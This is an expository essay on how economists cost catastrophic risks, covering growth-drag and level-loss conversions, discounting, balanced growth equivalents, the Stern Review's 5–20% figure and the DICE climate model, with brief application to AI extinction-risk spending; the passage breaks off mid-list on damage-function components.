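# Costing catastrophic risk: growth equivalents, integrated assessment models, discount rates and the case of AI

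## The question and the quantities it needs

Costing a catastrophic risk means putting a figure on a disaster that may never happen, so that a government can compare it with other dangers and with the cost of prevention. Economists developed most of the methods to study climate change. A smaller, newer literature applies them to pandemics, nuclear terrorism and advanced artificial intelligence. The figures come in several forms, and converting one into another requires extra assumptions.

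Suppose a finance ministry receives three warnings. The first is that annual economic growth will be 0.1 percentage points lower for the next century. The second is that output in 2100 will be 10% lower than it would otherwise have been. The third is that there is a 1% chance that everyone on Earth will die within ten years.

An official who ranks these three warnings by output lost in 2100 puts the 10% loss first. The slowdown comes second, because it will have reduced output by about 7% by then, and the extinction risk comes last, because a 1% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of 1%. A colleague who ranks them by expected deaths puts the extinction risk first. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, while the other two warnings include no estimate of deaths. Both officials have calculated correctly but in different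 units, and until they agree on one, there is no fact about which warning is the worst.

Even the two purely economic warnings are hard to compare. A 10% loss in 2100 could be a one-year slump or the low point of a long decline, and the figure alone does not show which.

### Six basic quantities

A growth rate is the yearly percentage change in output, and a level is the amount of output in a given year. An economy that starts at 100 and grows by 2% a year reaches 121.9 after ten years; at 1.9% it reaches 120.7, about 1% less. The missing 0.1 percentage points a year are a growth drag, and the 1% gap at the end is a level loss. If growth then returns to 2%, the drag ends but the gap remains. The same damage looks much smaller when stated as a growth drag than as a level loss. For example, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which does fiscal analysis for the US Congress, projected that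 climate change would lower US growth by 0.03 percentage points a year from 2020 to 2050. According to a summary by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, this would leave GDP 1.0% lower in 2050.

The present value of a future sum is the sum today that counts for as much, calculated using a discount rate. A loss of $100 in 2100, 74 years away, has a present value of $23 at a discount rate of 2% a year and $2.70 at 5%. For the same loss ten years away, the figures are $82 and $61. The choice of rate therefore matters much less for a danger in the next decade, but it can make the 10% loss in 2100 look large or trivial.

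Expected value is the average over all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A 1% chance of losing $100, and otherwise nothing, is an expected loss of $1. CBO (2025) estimated a 5% chance that rising temperatures will leave US GDP at least 21% lower. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that, on average, GDP in 2100 is 4% lower than if temperatures had stayed where they were after 2024. There is also a chance of about 5% that GDP ends up at least 6% higher. The worst 5% of cases therefore account for at least one percentage point of the 4% average loss (5% of 21%).

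A probability of catastrophe also needs a stated time period. The hazard rate is the probability per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a constant hazard rate h, the chance of avoiding the catastrophe for T years is e^(−hT), where e is about 2.718. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) models how much extinction risk faster growth could justify. It works through a hazard of 1% a year, a value Jones describes as made up, which gives humanity a 67% chance of surviving 40 years. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) instead uses a 1% risk that comes only once, over a decade or so. Over ten years, a hazard of 1% a year adds up to a 9.5% chance of extinction, nearly ten times the one-time risk.

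The last quantity is utility, the welfare that people get from what they consume. Economists need it because a dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one. The usual function is

u(C) = C^(1−η) / (1−η), or u(C) = log C when η = 1,

where C is consumption and η (the Greek letter eta) is the elasticity of marginal utility. When consumption rises by 1%, the value of one more dollar falls by about η%. To somebody who becomes twice as rich, an extra dollar is worth half as much as before if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, put the usual range in finance and macroeconomics at 2 to 5, or even higher.

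The same parameter also determines how much a person dislikes risk. If a coin toss halves a person's consumption on tails and leaves it unchanged on heads, the expected loss is 25%. With log utility, the person would accept a certain loss of 29% to avoid the toss, and with η = 2, a certain loss of 33%. The expected loss of output therefore understates the harm a gamble does to the people who face it, and the understatement grows with the size of the worst case.

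### The size of a loss, the worth of removing it, and what the next dollar buys

People arguing about catastrophic risk often confuse three questions: how large the loss would be, how much it would be worth paying to eliminate the risk, and what the next dollar spent on prevention achieves. A small example from Martin and Pindyck's 2015 paper shows how they differ.

Suppose there are two dates, now and later, with consumption of 1 at each, η equal to 2 and no discounting. A catastrophe is certain to halve consumption at the later date, so the loss is 50% of later consumption. Martin and Pindyck define willingness to pay as the largest share of consumption that society would give up, now and at every later date, to eliminate the threat. Here it is 33%. With the catastrophe, welfare is −1 now and −2 later, a total of −3. Giving up a third of consumption at both dates gives the same total, with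 welfare of −1.5 at each.

If society also faces a second, identical catastrophe that would halve later consumption again, the willingness to pay to remove only one of them rises to 40%, because people who expect to be poorer value each unit of consumption they can save more highly. Society would pay 60% to remove both, less than the 80% we would get by adding the two figures. So the value of removing a risk depends partly on what other risks society faces.

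Whether to act depends on the cost of prevention as well as on willingness to pay. Suppose averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each project passes the ordinary test on its own, because society would pay 40%. But once society has paid for one, averting the other is worth only 33% of the remaining consumption, which is less than its cost, so the best course is to avert exactly one. This complication matters for projects that take a noticeable share of the whole economy, but it hardly arises for a dam or a vaccine stockpile, which is too small to change how rich society is.

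The choice of unit also affects the decision rule. A referee pointed out to Martin and Pindyck that if both benefits and costs were expressed as changes in the growth rate, the interdependence between projects would vanish and the ordinary test could be applied to each project separately. Martin and Pindyck agreed with the mathematics but still used levels, because they found it much less reasonable to model the cost of prevention as a permanent reduction in growth, and because levels are the convention.

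How much an extra dollar reduces risk depends more on technology than on values, and for AI it is the quantity with the least evidence behind it. Jones, in the 2025 paper, assumes that extinction risk falls as spending rises, with diminishing returns. In his baseline, the risk is 1% with no spending. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The first year's GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and a second would lower it only to 0.625%. Spending is optimal when the last dollar reduces risk by just enough to make up for the consumption it displaces. If the risk is small and money does little to reduce it, the model's best budget can be zero, even though people would pay a good deal to eliminate the risk.

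Willingness to pay can be stated as a permanent tax, as in Martin and Pindyck's percentages, or as a single sum, and the two are easy to confuse. Jones's best-known figure, $100,000 per American to avoid a 1% risk of death, is a single sum, which he gets from the amounts that US agencies use to value a life saved. It can exceed a year's GDP per head (about $85,000) because the risk applies to all the years a person has left. Spread over the ten or twenty years in which the danger might arrive, it comes to 5 to 10% of income a year by Jones's estimate, before any allowance for how well the spending works.

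### Drag, collapse and extinction

The harms differ in kind. A steady drag kills nobody directly and may not show up in any single year's statistics. It also falls mostly on later generations, who on average will be much richer than people today if growth continues. At 2% growth, incomes a century from now are 7.2 times today's; at 1.9% they are 6.6 times today's. If η is 2, a dollar lost by someone a century from now counts about a fortieth as much as a dollar lost by someone today, before any discount for the date. How serious a drag is therefore depends heavily on how much weight one gives to small losses among the well-off.

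A collapse is a large, fairly sudden loss that most people survive. The most important factor is whether the economy recovers. If output drops by 20% and the gap closes evenly over ten years, the total loss is about one year's output. If growth instead resumes at its old rate from the lower base, the 20% gap never closes. The total loss is then ten years' output, provided each later year's gap, as a share of that year's output, counts for 2% less than the one before. Martin and Pindyck assume that each catastrophe permanently lowers the whole future path of consumption, which keeps their model tractable and makes the losses large. A war or financial crisis from which a country later recovered would need a different calculation.

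Output is a poor measure of the harm done by disasters that kill people. The influenza pandemic of 1918–1919 killed about 4 to 5% of the people of Europe and the United States, yet Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, observe that it had little effect on GDP or on what the survivors consumed. They therefore ask what fall in everyone's consumption would do as much harm as the deaths. In an earlier draft, *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* (Pindyck and Martin, 2017), they calculated that an event that kills 5% of the population is as bad as a 26% cut in everyone's consumption if η is 2, and a 21% cut if η is 4. Those figures assume that a life is worth seven times lifetime consumption, which is near the middle of the published estimates. The multiple is high because a person who dies loses all of their welfare, whereas a 5% fall in consumption reduces it only a little.

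Extinction differs in kind from the smaller losses on that scale. A pandemic certain to kill 1% of the world's people and a 1% chance that everyone dies have the same expected death toll, 80 million. But the survivors of the pandemic would have children and might recover what they lost, while extinction would make both impossible. The analyst therefore has to decide whether to count the people who would otherwise have been born.

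When η is above 1, the standard utility function falls towards minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. If death meant zero consumption, even the smallest chance of it would outweigh everything else. Modellers therefore have to choose the welfare of the dead separately. Jones, in the 2023 paper, sets it at zero and adds a constant to the utility of the living, so that being alive is worth something. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of AI scenarios and the willingness to pay for safety research, also sets the welfare of the dead at zero, and assumes that consumption never falls so low that life has negative value. The constant doesn't affect a comparison between two levels of consumption, but when death is a possible outcome, it helps determine how much risk is worth taking for a given gain in income.

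Climate economists supplied most of the tools because they had to weigh damage spread over a century or more against spending today, and they could usually state that damage as lost consumption or slower growth. The tools are harder to apply to AI because the danger may arrive within a decade or two and may include extinction, and because the same technology could make people far richer if things go well. In Jones's 2023 example, growth is 10% a year, compared with roughly 2% in the United States over the past 150 years. For climate change, η mostly determines how much people today should give up for richer descendants. In the AI models, it also determines how much a boom is worth, because when η is above 1, even limitless consumption adds only a finite amount of welfare.

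## Converting slower growth into lost output, and both into one permanent percentage

One formula puts the finance ministry's two economic warnings into the same unit. An economy with output Y that grows at rate g for T years ends up with Ye^(gT). With a drag d throughout, it ends up with Ye^((g−d)T), which is e^(−dT) times as much. The level loss L is therefore

L = 1 − e^(−dT).

Starting output and the underlying growth rate both cancel, so L can be calculated without knowing how fast the world economy will grow over the next century, which nobody knows. For a drag of 0.1 percentage points lasting 100 years, L is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%. This formula assumes continuous compounding. With yearly compounding, growth of 1.9% instead of 2% leaves a gap of 9.3%. When dT is small, L is roughly equal to dT. CBO's projected drag of 0.03 percentage points a year for 30 years gives 0.9% by this approximation,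 close to the 1.0% in the Niskanen Center's summary.

In the other direction, a loss of L after T years converts to a drag on growth of d = −log(1 − L)/T. A drag of 0.14 percentage points a year starting now would leave output 10% lower in 2100, 74 years away. The ministry's other warning, a drag of 0.1 points a year for a century, would leave output only 7% lower in 2100. But that drag would continue until 2126, and if the 10% loss turned out to be a one-year slump, the drag would do far more harm, even though it is smaller than the 0.14 points the 10% loss converts to.

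### The same loss as a delay

A level loss can also be stated as a delay. If output is a fraction L below where it would have been and the economy is growing at rate g, it reaches that level −log(1 − L)/g years late. At 2% growth, a 10% loss is a delay of 5.3 years, and the US loss of 1.0% in 2050 is a delay of six months. The growth rate does not cancel this time, so the same 10% loss is a delay of about one year in an economy growing at 10% a year and 21 years in one growing at 0.5%, while an economy that has stopped growing never recovers the loss.

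Christian Azar, an energy economist, and Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist, used this conversion to argue that the world could afford to cut emissions. Their paper *Are the economic costs of stabilizing the atmosphere prohibitive?* (2002) restated the cost as a few years' delay in getting richer. Down To Earth's *Myth exploded* (2002) reported their result that if people in 2100 were going to be five times as rich as people in 2002, tackling global warming would delay that wealth by two years.

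The two-year delay can be converted back into the other units. A fivefold rise over 98 years means growth of about 1.6% a year, so a two-year delay is equivalent to a level loss of 3.2% in 2100, or a drag of 0.03 percentage points a year. Because people in 2100 would be five times as rich, 3.2% of their income equals 16% of an average income in 2002. These figures all correctly describe the same cost, so a politician could make it sound large by quoting the 16%, or small by quoting the two years or the 0.03 points.

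Gerlagh and Papyrakis (2003), in *Are the economic costs of (non-)stabilising the atmosphere prohibitive?*, pointed out that the same argument applies to climate damage. Most studies also estimate that damage as a small loss of future welfare, equivalent to a short delay, so a reader could conclude that there is no hurry to prevent it. They traced the small damage figures to the assumption, shared by many of the models, that produced goods can fully replace environmental ones in the long run. If more income always makes up for a lost coastline or a failed monsoon, a few years of growth will make up for almost any loss. If some losses have no substitute, a delay in average income does not measure them. The conversion itself is valid, but its result depends on what the model assumes money can replace.

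### One percentage for ever

A level loss applies to a single date. To add up losses at many dates, an economist has to decide how much each date counts, using utility and pure time preference (ρ, the rate at which welfare counts for less merely because it comes later). Economists usually report the total as a permanent level loss, which is the percentage cut in consumption, from today onward, that would do the same harm.

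With log utility, the welfare of a consumption path is the sum of log C over all future dates, with weight e^(−ρt) on the date t years away.

- A permanent level loss L lowers log C by the same amount, −log(1 − L), at every date. The weights add up to 1/ρ, so the total harm is −log(1 − L)/ρ.
- A permanent drag d lowers log C by dt at date t, i.e. by nothing today, by d after a year and by 100d after a century. With the weights applied, the total harm is d/ρ².

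Setting the two totals equal gives −log(1 − L) = d/ρ, and so

L = 1 − e^(−d/ρ).

This is the earlier formula with T replaced by 1/ρ, because 1/ρ is the weighted average date. Converting a permanent drag into a permanent percentage therefore amounts to finding the level loss at that date. For a drag of 0.1 points, the loss is 3.3% at ρ = 3% (an average date 33 years away), 6.4% at 1.5% (67 years) and 63% at 0.1% (1,000 years).

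The 63% depends on the drag continuing for thousands of years, which no evidence could establish. The table shows what happens if the drag stops after a century and either growth resumes from the lower base or the economy returns immediately to its old path.

| Pure time preference ρ | Average date | Drag of 0.1 points for ever | Drag for 100 years, gap then stays | Drag for 100 years, gap then closes at once |
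|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 33 years | 3.3% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| 1.5% | 67 years | 6.4% | 5.0% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 63% | 9.1% | 0.5% |

What happens after the first century hardly matters at ρ = 3%, but it matters more than anything else at 0.1%. An analyst who uses 0.1% finds the largest loss in total welfare, yet a century's loss comes to only 0.5% a year in the last column, because she spreads it over the endless undamaged years that follow and gives them full weight too. A low ρ therefore produces a large permanent percentage only if the damage is also long-lasting.

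The curvature of utility matters as well. With η = 2, utility is −1/C, and a path that starts at C and grows at rate g has total welfare −1/(C(ρ + g)). A drag d changes this to −1/(C(ρ + g − d)), and a permanent level loss L changes it to −1/((1 − L)C(ρ + g)). The two do equal harm when

L = d/(ρ + g).

With η = 2 and growth of 2%, a permanent drag of 0.1 points is equivalent to a loss of 2.0% at ρ = 3%, 2.9% at 1.5% and 4.8% at 0.1%. The last figure was 63% with log utility. It is lower here because a 1% loss reduces utility only half as much once income has doubled. With log utility, a 1% loss reduces utility by the same amount at every income, which is why the log formula doesn't include growth.

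Every permanent percentage therefore already includes a discount rate and should not be discounted again. Two such percentages are comparable only if they were calculated with the same ρ and η, and if the losses last for the same period. With log utility, a 4% loss that lasts ten years is equivalent to a permanent loss of about 1% at ρ = 3% and 0.04% at ρ = 0.1%. Some published percentages cover only a limited period. Daniel, Litterman and colleagues estimated in *The welfare cost of delayed climate policy* that putting off the best carbon price for ten years costs about 4% of consumption per year of delay. (This is a delay in policy, whereas Azar and Schneider's two years is a delay in wealth.) That 4% is not directly comparable with a permanent 5% loss.

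### The balanced growth equivalent

A steady drag on growth is easy to convert into lost output. The output of a climate model is harder to summarize because it contains hundreds of possible futures, in which losses start small, speed up and sometimes grow uncontrollably. The balanced growth equivalent reduces all of these futures to a single number.

Mirrlees and Stern (1972) introduced the balanced growth equivalent in *Fairly Good Plans* to work out when a more sophisticated economic model is worth building, not to measure the effects of disasters. They needed to state welfare gains in a unit that people could judge. They observed that it helps no one to announce that a reform would yield 23 million units of social utility, whereas people can compare a gain equivalent to 5% of national income with the gains from other policies.

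They define the balanced growth equivalent of any consumption path, however irregular, as the starting level of the steadily growing path that gives the same welfare, by whatever measure of welfare one has chosen. A policy that raises the balanced growth equivalent by 3% is as good as having 3% more consumption for ever.

Mirrlees and Stern applied the balanced growth equivalent to national saving. In one of their examples, the ideal policy starts by saving 29% of income and gradually lowers the rate to 19%, which takes some theory to work out. Its balanced growth equivalent is 99.3% of initial output. Saving a constant 23% forever, which anybody could do, gives 99.0%, so the ideal policy is worth 0.3% of initial output more. As a rule of thumb, they suggested looking for a gain of at least 1% before working out a broad economic policy in detail.

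The 1972 definition did not include uncertainty. We can add it by replacing the welfare of the single path with the probability-weighted average welfare of all possible paths. Suppose that nothing happens for 100 years, and that a coin toss then decides whether consumption falls by 36% forever or stays as it was. The expected loss is 18%, but with log utility, people would regard the toss as equivalent to a certain, permanent loss of 20% that also starts in 100 years.

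The remaining step is to spread the loss over all dates. At ρ = 0.1%, a 20% loss that starts in 100 years is equivalent to an 18% loss that starts today. At 1.5% it is equivalent to a 4.9% loss, and at 3% to a 1.1% loss. An analyst who uses 0.1% would correctly report a loss of 18% "now and for ever", even though nobody alive today loses anything in this example.

Applied to the whole of the damage, this permanent percentage is the same thing as Martin and Pindyck's willingness to pay.

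### How the Stern Review reached 5% to 20%

In 2006, thirty-four years after *Fairly Good Plans*, Nicholas Stern published his review of the economics of climate change for the British Treasury. Chapter 6 expressed the total damage as a change in the balanced growth equivalent, and the headline estimate was a loss of 5% to 20%.

Yohe (2006), in *Some thoughts on the damage estimates presented in the Stern Review*, describes the Stern team's method. Simon Dietz, a member of the team, ran a climate-economy model called PAGE 1,000 times, drawing different values for its uncertain parameters each time. Each run gave a path of world average consumption per head up to 2200, and the team added a term for later years. They calculated the discounted utility of each run, using log utility and ρ = 0.1%, and took the average. They then found the level of consumption today that would give the same welfare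 if it grew at 1.3% a year with certainty. The loss is the gap between that level and the one for a world without climate damage. The choice of 1.3% doesn't affect the percentage loss as long as both paths use it, because it cancels, just as g did in the log formula.

The 5% covers damage to markets plus an allowance for abrupt catastrophe. With average parameters, the risk of catastrophe begins at about 5°C of warming and rises by ten percentage points with each further degree. Including damage to health and the environment raises the mean loss to 10.9%. If the climate also responds more strongly to emissions than in the central estimates, the mean loss is 14.4%, and the middle 90% of the runs lie between 2.7% and 32.6%. The rest of the increase to 20% comes from giving extra weight to losses in poor regions. The team did not calculate this weight but guessed that it might add about a quarter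 to the damage, which would take 14.4% to 18%.

Yohe recalculated the means for higher values of ρ, using an approximation to the Review's average paths:

| What the damage includes | Stern Review, ρ = 0.1% | Yohe, ρ = 0.1% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 2% | ρ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets and catastrophe | 5.0% | 4.0% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| The same, with a more sensitive climate | 6.9% | 5.7% | 2.1% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
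| The same, with health and environment | 14.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% | 1.8% | 1.1% |

His figures at 0.1% are lower than the Review's partly because he used the utility of the average path instead of the average utility of all the paths, which leaves out the extra harm from uncertainty. Along each row, moving from 0.1% to 3% cuts the loss by about nine-tenths, even though the warming and the damage in every year stay the same. Yohe also found that the years after 2200, beyond the end of the model run, account for more than half of the loss at 0.1% but 3% of it or less at 3%. The Review's percentage therefore mostly reflects losses to people who will be born centuries from now, and it depends heavily on an extrapolation. The main dispute about the Review became whether 0.1% was the right choice, which depends more on ethics and interest rates than on the conversion.

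David Anthoff and Richard Tol found that the Review's printed equation for the balanced growth equivalent was wrong. Among other errors, it used the utility function for η ≠ 1 in a passage that assumes η = 1. Members of Stern's team privately confirmed the errors and said the team had used the correct equations in its calculations. Anthoff and Tol accepted this, but could not check it because the source code was not available.

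### The same measure in another model

In *The Impact of Climate Change on the Balanced-Growth-Equivalent* (2008), a working paper that a journal published in 2009, Anthoff and Tol applied the Review's measure of welfare to a different climate-economy model, FUND, which divides the world into 16 regions. They varied ρ from 0.1% to 3% and η from 1 to 2, and used five scenarios for population, income and emissions.

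With a single average consumption level for the world, as in the Review, the damage ranged from −0.3% (a small net benefit) to 4.7%. With the Review's scenario and values of ρ and η, FUND gave 3.4%. Anthoff and Tol attributed the gap mainly to differences between the models. In FUND, moderate warming can bring net benefits, at least in some regions and for a time, whereas PAGE never allows a net benefit for the whole world. FUND also makes regions less vulnerable as they grow richer, while PAGE holds vulnerability constant.

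They then gave each region its own consumption and added up utility across regions, which Stern's team had recommended but not had time to do. The range became 0.7% to 1,277%.

Anthoff and Tol's figure of 1,277% can exceed 100% because it measures the gain from removing the damage as a percentage of the damaged path. A gain of 25% on that scale is a loss of 20% from the undamaged path, and a gain of 1,277% is a loss of 93%. The loss is this large because some regions become extremely poor in a few runs. With η = 2, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so a few bad outcomes in one or two regions can dominate the average for the whole world. When Anthoff and Tol switched off the uncertainty, the largest regional figure was below 4%. I would read the 93% as evidence of how the welfare function behaves when consumption is near zero, not as an estimate of what climate change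 will do.

In the same exercise, a higher η lowered the damage when the calculation used one world average, but raised it when the calculation included separate regions and uncertainty. With one average, a higher η gave less weight to losses among richer descendants, as in the formula d/(ρ + g). With regions and uncertainty, it also increased the aversion to risk and the weight on the poor, and these effects outweighed the discounting. Critics of the Review who wanted a higher η, to bring its discount rate closer to market rates, would have got a larger damage figure from a regional calculation.

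### What "slightly less rich in 2100" leaves out

Azar and Schneider's way of stating the cost is useful. Stating it as a delay of two years reminds people that their descendants are likely to be much richer with or without a climate policy, whereas an estimate in trillions of dollars suggests ruin. Down To Earth set the figure against President George W. Bush's claims that international efforts on climate would damage the world's economies, and it is a fair answer to them. The figure also requires no value for ρ or η, so people can use it without first settling the ethics of discounting.

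But it describes an average person, and the same average can come from almost any distribution. Suppose a world has two groups of equal size, one with an income of 9 and the other with an income of 1, and total income falls by 3%. Each member loses 3.3% if the rich group bears the whole loss, and 30% if the poor group does. With log utility, the first loss is as bad as a 1.7% cut in everyone's income, and the second is as bad as a 16% cut. In both cases the world is 3% less rich, which at 2% growth is a delay of a year and a half.

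What We Owe the Future's *Climate Change Longtermism* (2023) notes that many low- and middle-income countries have essentially never had a sustained rise in living standards, and that climate change may leave a significant fraction of them worse off than they are today. The delay figure is reassuring because it assumes that growth will still make everyone richer, only a few years later. That assumption may be false for people in these countries.

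The average also hides the tail of bad outcomes. Anthoff and Tol's results make it possible to see the size of both omissions, because they ran FUND with and without regions and with and without uncertainty. These are the gains from removing all climate damage on the Review's scenario, with η = 1 and ρ = 0.1%:

| | One world average | 16 regions |
|---|---|---|
| Best-guess parameters only | 1.6% | 3.2% |
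| Average over uncertain outcomes | 3.4% | 10.2% |

Accounting for differences between regions doubles the figure, and allowing for uncertainty roughly doubles it. Doing both multiplies it by more than six, because the worst outcomes tend to hit regions that are already poor. A delay calculated from the top left-hand cell would be accurate for the average person in the expected future but would miss most of the harm.

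### What "20% for ever" leaves out

Readers can make the opposite mistake with the permanent percentage. Grist's *Climate change economics* reproduces the Review's summary, which says that inaction would be equivalent to "losing at least 5% of global GDP each year, now and forever". A reader who overlooks "equivalent to" will picture an economy that is already 5% smaller. Yohe stressed that the percentage is not a loss that anyone would experience in a particular year, and that neither the Review nor its figures implied a cut of 5% or 20% in 2006. The Review also calculated the percentage from consumption per head, so it is not strictly a share of GDP.

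Stern's slides for the Foundation for Science and Technology (2006) illustrate this by plotting consumption over time along three paths: one without climate change, one with unabated climate change, and the balanced growth equivalent. The damaged path starts level with the undamaged one and falls further and further behind. The equivalent path is a straight line on the chart's logarithmic scale and must start below the other two, so it overstates the loss in the early years and understates it later.

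Converting the headline loss back into a drag on growth also shows how much the unit matters. With the Review's own parameters, log utility and ρ = 0.1%, a permanent loss of 5% does as much harm as a permanent drag of 0.005 percentage points a year, and a loss of 20% does as much as a drag of 0.022 points. The drags sound much less alarming, though they describe the same loss of welfare. They are small because they would run for thousands of years. People are bad at imagining what a tiny drag does over that time, and no better at imagining a 20% cut today that stands for losses in the 23rd century.

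The percentage also misleads when people compare it with the cost of prevention. The Review set its 5% to 20% against a cost of about 1% for cutting emissions. Yohe objected that the 1% was a share of world output in the years up to 2050, not a balanced growth equivalent, and that it seemed to leave out later costs. The spending also wouldn't prevent all the damage, because the Review's target for greenhouse gases would still have allowed warming of between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. Using the Review's scenario and parameters, Anthoff and Tol estimated that removing all climate damage at no cost would be worth 3.4%, while the best carbon tax they could find would be worth 1.35%. With regional utilities the figures were 10.2% and 4.5%. In both cases the tax achieves less than half of the gain that the headline percentage seems to suggest. Yohe still thought the case for acting soon was undeniable.

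Mirrlees and Stern made most of the case for a figure like "20% for ever" in 1972. A permanent percentage lets a government compare a climate policy with a tax reform or a change in trade policy, even when the benefits arrive at quite different times. A delay or a level loss in 2100 doesn't allow that comparison. Mirrlees and Stern add in a footnote that the percentage can also be used to check the welfare function. If the function assigns a tiny difference to two situations when one is plainly much better, that is a good reason to change it. An implausibly large difference should prompt the same check, and Anthoff and Tol's 1,277% is the kind of result that ought to do so.

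Stern's team also played down the number's importance. *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)* (2007), their reply to critics, argued that the case for action rested primarily on the separate physical effects of warming, such as changes in the water cycle, sea level and extreme events. It described the modelling over centuries that produced the single percentage as "grossly simplistic". That is a reasonable position for an economist, but the team had put the percentage in the summary, and people remembered it.

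## How an integrated assessment model produces a cost

Estimates of the loss from climate change usually come from an integrated assessment model, which joins a model of the economy to a model of the climate. Examples include PAGE, FUND and the most widely used, DICE (the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy). The Yale economist William Nordhaus developed DICE around 1990 and has revised it several times since. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the DICE-2023 version. Many of the parameter values below come from the working paper of the same title (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023).

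### One pass through DICE

DICE treats the world as a single economy that makes a single good, and it moves forward five years at a time. Each step starts with output before any climate losses:

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7,

where K is the stock of capital, L is the population and A is productivity. Barrage and Nordhaus fix the paths of population and productivity in advance, so a hotter climate can't change either of them.

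Output causes emissions. In 2020, each $1,000 of output released about 0.29 tonnes of carbon dioxide from industry, a ratio (σ) that at first falls by 1.5% a year even without climate policy. If policy removes a share μ of emissions, what remains is

E = (σY + other emissions) × (1 − μ),

where the other emissions come from land use and from gases such as methane.

Some of the carbon dioxide stays in the air and the rest goes into the oceans and the land, which absorb less of each new tonne as they fill up. Barrage and Nordhaus cite a comparison of detailed carbon-cycle models in which 30% of a pulse of 100 billion tonnes of carbon was still in the air after a century, but 70% of a pulse of 5,000 billion tonnes was. DICE models small pulses well but very large ones poorly.

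Carbon in the air then raises the temperature. If the amount stayed at M billion tonnes for centuries, it would eventually warm the world by

T = 3 × log₂(M/588)

degrees Celsius, where 588 billion tonnes is the amount before industrialization. Each doubling therefore adds 3°C. About 1.7°C of this arrives with a lag of around four years, and the other 1.3°C with a lag of 236 years, because the deep ocean warms slowly.

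The damage function turns the temperature into a share of output lost:

D = 0.003467 × T².

The loss from warming is 0.35% of output at 1°C, 3.1% at 3°C and 7.0% at 4.5°C. Cutting a fraction μ of emissions also uses up a share B of output. In 2020, B = 0.109 × μ^2.6, so halving emissions would cost 1.8% of output and eliminating them 10.9%. The cost of eliminating them falls to 2.7% by 2100.

After both deductions, the world has

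(1 − D) × (1 − B) × Y

to divide between consumption and investment. Investment adds to the capital available in the next step, so damage in one period leaves the economy with slightly less capital in the next. Apart from that, damage doesn't carry over. Nath, Ramey and Klenow (2025), in *How Much Will Global Warming Cool Global Growth?*, note that in DICE the warming in each period affects output only in that period, and whether this is realistic is a major dispute in its own right.

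Finally, the model converts consumption per head into utility with η = 1.5, multiplies by population, discounts, and adds up all the periods to get total welfare. In the 2024 version, the discount rate on goods starts at 4.5% a year and declines over time. A solver then searches for the path of emission cuts that maximises total welfare. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus*, which uses a modified DICE, explains that in every period on the best path, the cost of avoiding one more tonne equals the damage that tonne would do.

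The results for four policies are:

| Policy | Emissions cut in 2050 | Warming in 2100 | Output lost to damage in 2100 | Gain over current policies (present value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies continue | 10% | 3.6°C | 4.4% | – |
| Paris pledges, extended | 27% | about 3°C | 3.1% | $85 trillion |
| Best path | 39% | 2.6°C | 2.3% | $120 trillion |
| Best path that stays below 2°C | 55% | 2.0°C | 1.4% | $107 trillion |

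The 2°C limit prevents more damage than the best path but costs more to achieve, so its net gain is smaller. All of these figures are based on the assumption that every country takes part and cuts emissions wherever it is cheapest, which Barrage and Nordhaus themselves call highly optimistic.

### What one extra tonne costs

The social cost of carbon is the present value of all the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to calculate it. The modeller runs the model once with the expected emissions and again with a small extra pulse in one year, then divides the difference in discounted damage by the number of tonnes in the pulse.

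As an illustration with round numbers, suppose a pulse of a billion tonnes today makes the world 0.0005°C warmer 80 years from now, when it is already 3°C warmer than before industrialization and annual output is $400 trillion. Because damage rises with the square of warming, the extra loss is 2 × 0.003467 × 3 × 0.0005, or about 0.001% of output. That is $4.2 billion, or $4.20 per tonne, for that one year. Discounted at 4.5% a year, the $4.20 is worth 12 cents today, while at 2% it is worth 85 cents. The social cost of carbon is the sum of these discounted amounts over all future years.

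In DICE-2023, a tonne emitted in 2020 costs $66 if current policies continue. It costs $50 on the best path, because the world is cooler and an extra fraction of a degree does less harm. When Barrage and Nordhaus use a constant discount rate instead of their own method, the cost is $32 at 5% a year, $87 at 3%, $176 at 2% and $485 at 1%.

### What this adds to a growth conversion

In DICE, output in 2100 under current policies is 4.4% lower than it would be without warming. If all of that loss built up after 2020, it would be equivalent to lowering annual growth by 0.06 percentage points. An official who knew only this growth figure could compare it with other drags on growth, but could not work out what to do about it.

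The model lets the official trace the loss back through temperature and carbon to emissions. It also shows when the loss occurs. A constant drag opens a gap at a steady pace, whereas in DICE the loss reaches 2.2% of output at 2.5°C of warming and then doubles by 3.6°C. Part of each tonne emitted now stays in the air for centuries, so the warming outlasts the people who caused it, and a late policy can't undo it quickly.

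In DICE, policy also affects the loss. Cutting emissions reduces later damage but uses resources that people could have consumed or invested. The growth conversion does not include policy, so an official using it would have to estimate two drags by some other method, one with a given policy and one without it.

The most useful addition is a price for each additional unit of prevention. Given a social cost of carbon of $66 a tonne, a regulator can conclude that a more efficient boiler is worth requiring if it costs $40 for every tonne it saves, but not if it costs $100. The regulator could not decide this from a total loss of 4.4%.

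### Where the 3.1% comes from

All of these results depend on the damage function, which Barrage and Nordhaus call one of the thorniest issues in climate economics. Their estimate of damage at 3°C of warming has three parts:

- 1.6% of output comes from a synthesis of published studies. The equivalent figure for the 2016 version was 1.2%. The studies generally leave out biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest.
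- 1.0% is for tipping points, meaning large and often irreversible changes such as the collapse of an ice sheet. It comes from a single study by Simon Dietz and colleagues.
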